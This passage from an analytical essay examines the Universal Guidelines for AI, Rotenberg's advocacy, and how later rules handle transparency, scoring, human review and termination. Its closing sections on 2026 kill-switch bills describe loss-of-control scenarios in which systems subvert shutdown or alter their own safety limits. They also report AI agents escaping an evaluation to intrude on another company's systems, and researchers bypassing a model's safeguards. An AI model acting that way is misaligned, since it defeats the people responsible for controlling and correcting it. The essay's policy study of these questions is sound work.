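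As a member of AIGO, Rotenberg could propose wording, object to it and try to persuade other members. Only the OECD's member governments, acting through its Council, could adopt the principles, so he had no vote on the final version and no veto.

A week before the Guidelines were released in Brussels, CSISAC was planning to make them its main reference on AI and to propose them as one of the references for the OECD's policy. In a November 2018 speech to the OECD's Global Strategy Group, a meeting of senior officials in Paris, Rotenberg went further and urged member countries to endorse the Guidelines, according to EPIC. He accepted that AI might help with problems such as climate change, but called for public participation in policy and for "guidelines at the outset" to protect democratic values and human rights. The governments adopted their own principles in May 2019.

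In the 2023 podcast, Rotenberg called the OECD principles very good but "more limited than what was required". He thought the governments had been reluctant to tackle hard problems, especially the need to prohibit some AI technologies. He said the Guidelines "were intended to cover a lot of the ground" that the OECD principles did not reach. But he was already asking governments to endorse the Guidelines in November 2018, while the OECD's text was unfinished, so he may not have meant them only as a complement to it. He may have wanted both to get as much as possible into the OECD principles and to have a stronger text available for whatever the governments left out.

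He spoke at the OECD again in early 2020, at the launch of its AI observatory, which tracks national policies. He warned that automated decisions were already reproducing bias, especially in criminal justice. CSISAC's *AI Challenges Need to be Addressed* (2020) reported that he held up the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines as a model. He said those had appeared more than a decade before the modern internet, but "we don't have that time" with AI. He cited the broad support for the Universal Guidelines to stress the importance of fairness, accountability and transparency. By then the OECD had its own principles, and the report of his remarks mentions no new request for governments to endorse the Guidelines.

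### An AI bill of rights

In 2021, President Biden's science advisers Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson proposed a bill of rights for AI. This gave Rotenberg another opening in Washington. In an article that November, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg argued that the proposal looked very much like the Guidelines, and made four recommendations:

- **Clarity:** choose a small number of powerful principles, without unnecessary qualifiers, loopholes or exceptions.
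- **Continuity:** build on earlier work, including the Guidelines and newer international frameworks.
- **Bipartisanship:** seek support from both parties.
- **Speed:** do not delay.

The first recommendation is stricter than the Guidelines, whose drafters had added qualifiers such as "unfair" before "bias". The two sides of a negotiation usually disagree about whether a qualifier is "unnecessary".

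Alongside the fourth recommendation, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg admitted that the many ethics frameworks for AI had "done little to curb unfair business practices or government surveillance ambitions". They didn't exempt the Guidelines, which were three years old and had no means of enforcement. They considered ethics a starting point but not the endpoint. They called for fairer and more transparent automated hiring, and for independent authorities to scrutinise AI in the courts.

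The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. That month Rotenberg compared it with a 1973 government report, *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, according to the list of his articles in CAIDP's *Commentaries*. The 1973 report set out an early version of fair information practices, on which the Guidelines also drew.

### CAIDP's index and the fifth anniversary

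CAIDP's main publication is an annual index that rates countries on AI and democratic values. The April 2023 edition scored 75 countries on 12 metrics and sorted them into five tiers. Merve Hickok, then CAIDP's president and research director, described the method on the Carnegie Council podcast. Canada, Germany and South Korea were in the top tier, mainly because they kept their promises, while the United States was in the middle.

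The Guidelines seem to have only a background role in the ratings. Hickok mentioned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the OECD principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as commitments that the index checks, along with norms such as transparency and fairness, but she did not mention the Guidelines. This makes sense because the index compares governments' promises with their conduct, and governments had not promised to follow the Guidelines. Rotenberg considered the index very influential in CAIDP's discussions with EU lawmakers, though he gave no example of a provision it had changed.

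Hickok also testified for CAIDP before a House committee in March 2023, saying that the country lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage AI. Rotenberg praised her answer and said that it and statements by others had helped bring about "remarkable progress" in the following months. That progress was mostly hearings and proposals.

He defended the Guidelines more directly when Wallach asked him about generative AI. He wasn't sure that the drafters had been aware of it in 2018, but he thought the principles on data quality and fairness were relevant to copyright and bias. He also argued that people worried about existential risk could look to the termination obligation, which he said requires whoever deployed a system to take it down if human control is lost.

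CAIDP held a two-hour conference for the Guidelines' fifth anniversary on 5 October 2023. Rotenberg opened and closed it, Kisselburgh spoke about the Guidelines' origins, and Wonki Min, the former chair of AIGO, discussed their influence. CAIDP also selected papers from researchers around the world for the programme, and several of these researchers proposed changes to the Guidelines. Niharika Gujela and Jens Meijen proposed a new obligation to cover environmental and informational risks. Brian Zhou and Arik Karim wanted an update for generative AI. Heramb Podar wrote about the Guidelines' "blind spot" on existential risk, although Rotenberg had just recommended them on that subject. Claudio Mutua instead argued that Kenya should base its AI policy and legislation on the Guidelines.

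### Binding law and red lines

Rotenberg still cites the Guidelines, but now mainly as an early source for limits he wants governments to enforce. In November 2025 he gave a lecture on "red lines", meaning uses or kinds of AI that should be off limits. The abstract published by TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, describes a new red lines initiative that builds on an earlier principle, the termination obligation. It cites the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention as frameworks that turn such concerns into concrete prohibitions.

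He had supported red lines before. The Guidelines already contained two prohibitions, and in April 2019 he wrote in the *New York Times* that democratic countries should "establish red lines for certain A.I. applications". In 2018 he could offer governments a model to copy, and by 2025 he could point to legislation and a treaty.

His recent publications also deal with law. In 2025 he wrote about the Council of Europe's AI convention for *International Legal Materials*, a journal that reproduces important legal documents, and about US policy for the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, in an article subtitled "Continuity, Contradictions, and Global Consequences". According to his biography at TU Wien, he had served on the Council of Europe's AI committee. In January 2023 he, Hickok and Karine Caunes had published an article accusing the Council of creating "a black box for AI policy".

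CAIDP continues to rate governments. Rotenberg (2026) presented the findings of its latest index in Toronto on 11 May 2026, in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*. He introduced CAIDP as an organisation working to align AI with democratic values, human rights and the rule of law.

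## Have later AI rules followed the Guidelines, and do the objections hold?

EPIC and CAIDP have both made large claims for the Guidelines. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018) called them "the first human rights framework for AI" before their release, and Kisselburgh and Rotenberg repeated the phrase in 2021. In 2023 CAIDP added that many of the principles had been adopted in national law and international policy frameworks over the previous five years.

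### The claim to be first

Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration on 16 May 2018, five months before the Brussels release. Access Now (2018) described it as "a declaration on human rights and artificial intelligence". Its full title, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, mentions only machine learning, but the drafters said many of its norms apply equally to AI in general.

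The Toronto Declaration also focuses more on human rights than the Guidelines do. It starts from binding international law, separates the duties of states from the responsibilities of companies, and has a section on the right to an effective remedy. The Guidelines mention human rights once, in the preamble, and contain no right to a remedy.

EPIC's best defence is the Guidelines' breadth. The Toronto Declaration concentrates on discrimination and only notes that machine learning can harm other rights, such as privacy. The Guidelines also cover secret profiling, physical danger and loss of control. EPIC could reasonably have called them one of the first broad statements of rights and duties for AI. The words "one of" are necessary because the privacy consultant Roger Clarke lists sixteen earlier sets of principles, though many of those are codes of ethics or company policies.

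### Transparency

CAIDP's claim is harder to test, because a principle can appear in later rules without coming from the Guidelines. Similar wording is some evidence of influence, but it is weaker evidence if both texts could have borrowed from the same older law. An acknowledgement by someone who worked on the later text would be better evidence.

The OECD's wording on transparency is close to that of the Guidelines. The first principle of the Guidelines gives people access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind a decision. Seven months later, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called for plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind a prediction, recommendation or decision. The timing also fits, since AIGO, the expert group to which Rotenberg belonged, held its four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019.

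But the idea and some of the wording are older than both texts. The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive also referred to the logic. US credit law already required disclosure of the "key factors" that had lowered a person's credit score. Someone who knew both bodies of law could have combined "factors" and "logic" independently. Borrowing is still plausible, because the words appear in the same order in both texts and some of the same people were involved. But the OECD credited nobody by name, and the recommendation's opening refers only to important work in "non-governmental fora".

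The governments also changed the substance. They dropped "techniques" and turned a right into something that developers and operators "should" provide, as appropriate to the context. But they wanted the information to help people challenge decisions that had harmed them, a purpose the first principle does not mention. The OECD text improved on the Guidelines by the standard Rotenberg (2026) set in a January essay, where he argued that an explanation nobody can challenge does little to protect rights.

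The GDPR is the most obvious example of the transparency principle in binding law, but it can't support CAIDP's claim because it is one of the Guidelines' sources, as the Memorandum acknowledges.

### Scoring by governments and companies

The drafters had a weak reason for leaving companies out of the scoring ban, which was that competition and regulation might restrain them. Competition doesn't help a rejected tenant if every landlord in the city buys the same score. Regulation can restrain companies only after somebody has written it, and the drafters were offering the Guidelines as a model for such rules.

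Later texts have mostly abandoned the distinction:

| Text | Whom it covers | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2018 | National governments | Keeping a general-purpose score on citizens or residents, even if nobody uses it |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Governments and companies, without legal force | Using AI systems for social scoring |
| European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, 2021 | Public authorities and those acting for them | Scores that lead to unfair treatment of certain kinds |
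| EU AI Act, 2024 | Governments and companies | Scores based on social behaviour or personal traits that lead to unfair treatment of certain kinds |

Under Article 5 of the AI Act, the treatment must be harmful, and it must also be unjustified, disproportionate, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A letting agency that used AI to score applicants' trustworthiness from their social media posts, and refused homes on that basis, could violate the Act but would not violate the eleventh principle.

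The Guidelines are stricter with governments. They prohibit the score itself, so a ministry could not keep one for later use, and they apply even if officials calculate the score without AI.

The case for influence is weaker here than on transparency. UNESCO based its recommendation on international human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg were "especially pleased" in 2021 that UNESCO and the EU both proposed bans, but they did not say either had taken the idea from the Guidelines. They illustrated the danger with China's social scoring system, which worried many people in the debate and could have led each body to propose a ban independently.

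Rotenberg now goes further than the eleventh principle. In his January 2026 essay, he included social scoring "by governments or private actors" among the practices that transparency alone cannot make acceptable. That scope is close to the AI Act's, and it largely undermines the Memorandum's reason for exempting companies.

### Human determination

Under The Public Voice's softer reading of the second principle, when no person can decide before a machine acts, a person only has to review the failure afterward. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, this means an investigation and someone to hold responsible, but not that a person could have prevented the collision.

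The weaker reading also depends on someone noticing the failure. A collision is obvious, but a loan applicant may never learn that the bank's model counted a stranger's debt against her. Rotenberg conceded in 2026 that individuals can't realistically find errors in complex systems by themselves, and called for courts, regulators and ombudspersons to help.

The phrase "human determination" is the best textual evidence that the Guidelines influenced the OECD. In 2019 the OECD gave "capacity for human determination" as an example of the safeguards that AI developers and operators should put in place, while the GDPR calls a similar safeguard "human intervention". A month after the OECD adopted its principles, the G20 countries, which include China and Russia, drew their own AI principles from them.

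Even so, a "capacity" is much less than a right. An operator could build in a way for staff to overrule the system without giving any particular person access to it. The OECD also replaced the phrase with "human agency and oversight" when it revised the principles in 2024. Wonki Min, who chaired AIGO, might be able to say where the phrase came from, but the agenda CAIDP published for its 2023 conference contains only the title of his session.

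A more basic objection is that human reviewers may not catch a machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%.

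This is strong evidence against relying on a person who routinely approves a system's output. It is less relevant to appeals, because a reviewer handling a complaint already has a reason to suspect a mistake. The Memorandum's weaker version of the right may therefore work better in practice than requiring a person to approve every decision, provided that people find out when something has gone wrong. Rotenberg warned of the opposite outcome, in which automated systems decide by default and human review becomes a formality.

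### Termination

Supporters of the Guidelines connect the twelfth principle with advanced AI more often than any other. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg explained in 2021 that it requires an institution to keep control of the system as a whole and to end the system if that becomes impossible. They said this involves more than having a "human-in-the-loop", a person who takes part in individual decisions. They applied the principle to systems ranging from power grid controllers to semi-autonomous weapons.

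The termination principle has a logical gap. An institution that can still switch a system off arguably still has control, so the obligation does not yet apply, while one that can't is bound by the obligation but has no means of meeting it. The principle makes more sense if "control" means control of the system's behaviour. Operators who can no longer direct a system must then use whatever means remain to stop it. Even so, they need a shutdown method prepared in advance, which the text does not explicitly require.

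The OECD's 2024 revision covers this preparation. It calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. The 2019 version only noted that an operator may decide to retire a system at any point during its use. Under the revision, an operator would have to prepare for trouble well before control became impossible. But the OECD text does not oblige anyone to use the mechanism, whereas the twelfth principle does. The two complement each other, but their different wording gives little reason to think that one came from the other, and factories and refineries had emergency shutdown systems long before either.

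The hardest objection concerns how to decide when a system must be deactivated. Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, raised it in *Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI* (2023), a paper for the Guidelines' fifth anniversary. He recommended that organisations define the conditions for deactivation in advance, but warned that a comprehensive list would be difficult to write. He also pointed out that deactivation can degrade services, so operators need a fallback. A grid operator that shut down its controller to prevent a blackout could cause one if it had no backup.

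### The 2026 dispute over kill switches

American legislators tried to define the trigger in 2026. On 23 July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, subverts a shutdown mechanism or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

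This is much clearer than "no longer possible", but also much broader. A system could pursue an unintended goal for a few minutes while its operators could still stop it. The bill deals with this partly by allowing graduated responses, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The twelfth principle needs a higher threshold because its only response is termination.

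The bill combines two powers that critics and supporters often discuss together:

- **The operator's duty:** a company must maintain the technical ability to stop its own system.
- **The government's power:** if a serious incident occurs, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to act, with fines of up to $20 million a day for violations.

The Guidelines contain only a duty of the first kind, and it requires shutting a system down, not just being able to do so. They give no official the power to order a shutdown.

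The bill's duty also covers far fewer institutions. It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million in a year from a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It would probably exclude a utility's specialised grid controller and most military systems, although Kisselburgh and Rotenberg chose these as their examples. In an article republished by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill does not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under the twelfth principle, whoever sets up a system with such a model is responsible for ending it.

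Most of the criticism concerns the government's power. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* argues that a remote shutdown mechanism would attract hackers, that someone could forge a shutdown order, and that foreign customers would lose confidence in American AI. The last concern has a real precedent. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. Access began to return at the end of the month, and allied governments had mixed reactions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The US government evidently had some power to stop a model without a new law.

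These arguments do little to weaken the case for the Guidelines. The Center for Data Innovation itself pointed out that companies can already build tools to shut down their own services, which suggests that operators can meet their duty. Its more relevant objection is that a shutdown may come too late or achieve too little. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took four days to publicly link its agents to the intrusion. It also had to revoke stolen credentials and rebuild compromised infrastructure, which switching off the agents would not have done.

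The incident also shows how little the twelfth principle might require in practice. OpenAI eventually contained the agents, so it could argue that human control had remained possible throughout. The House bill has a possible loophole too. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in August, and the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill's exception for structured testing still applied once the agents had escaped.

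*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains why no single switch would be enough. A company can deal with one malicious customer by blocking an account, but stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may take several firms, some of which control only the network or the chips. Whoever orders a shutdown has to know where the incident started and who can stop it with the least disruption. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers had left unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The twelfth principle gives the task to the institution that established the system, but offers little guidance on what to shut off or when.

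Some opponents reject mandatory kill switches altogether. The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen called the idea good science fiction but bad policy in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government also rejected calls for a kill switch.

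US Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent for a similar bill in September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*.

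The idea has support elsewhere. California's governor ordered officials to develop recommendations that include a kill switch, and Australian legislators received a bill on the subject. Twenty governments and the EU also adopted a call for control of the most advanced models, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November, Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the House bill before its newly elected members take office in January.

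The House bill does not mention the Guidelines. The twelfth principle included part of the bill's content almost eight years earlier, but there is no evidence that it influenced the sponsors, who had the summer's incidents to respond to.

### Principles without instructions

More broadly, Gupta criticised the Guidelines for describing good intentions without explaining how to carry them out. He was sympathetic to them and thought that many later initiatives had borrowed from them, though he named none. He was concerned about what happens inside an organisation that has accepted the principles but faces deadlines, competing goals and a shortage of staff.

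Gupta therefore proposed technical and organisational measures for each principle and described the likely difficulties. For human determination, an organisation would need an interface for passing cases to reviewers, criteria for choosing the cases, and trained people to handle them. He warned that human review, while solving an accountability problem, could be unfair because reviewers might give different answers to two applicants with the same file.

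Some of his measures don't fit the principles well. For the scoring ban, he recommended separate models for separate tasks. But a government could combine the outputs of several narrow models into one general-purpose score, and it could use one broad model without scoring anybody. His proposal rather supports his complaint, because it shows how easily a reader can misunderstand what a one-sentence principle is meant to prevent.

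Kisselburgh and Rotenberg advised the White House in 2021 to choose a few clear principles. They were not replying to Gupta, but their advice applies to his criticism. On this view, legislators and regulators should supply the missing detail, because a company that writes its own instructions can include exceptions for itself. Rotenberg went further in 2026, calling principles and best practices "necessary, but insufficient". He wanted impact assessments, documentation, independent audits and continuous monitoring, backed by authorities with enough expertise and legal power to intervene.

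Rotenberg and Gupta disagree less than they seem to, since Gupta also wanted outside auditors and regulators. Rotenberg is right that voluntary instructions would not bind a reluctant company, but legislation doesn't remove the difficulties Gupta identified. The House bill takes fifteen pages to cover roughly what the twelfth principle covers in one sentence, and it still leaves the Secretary of Homeland Security to update every year which companies and systems are subject to it.
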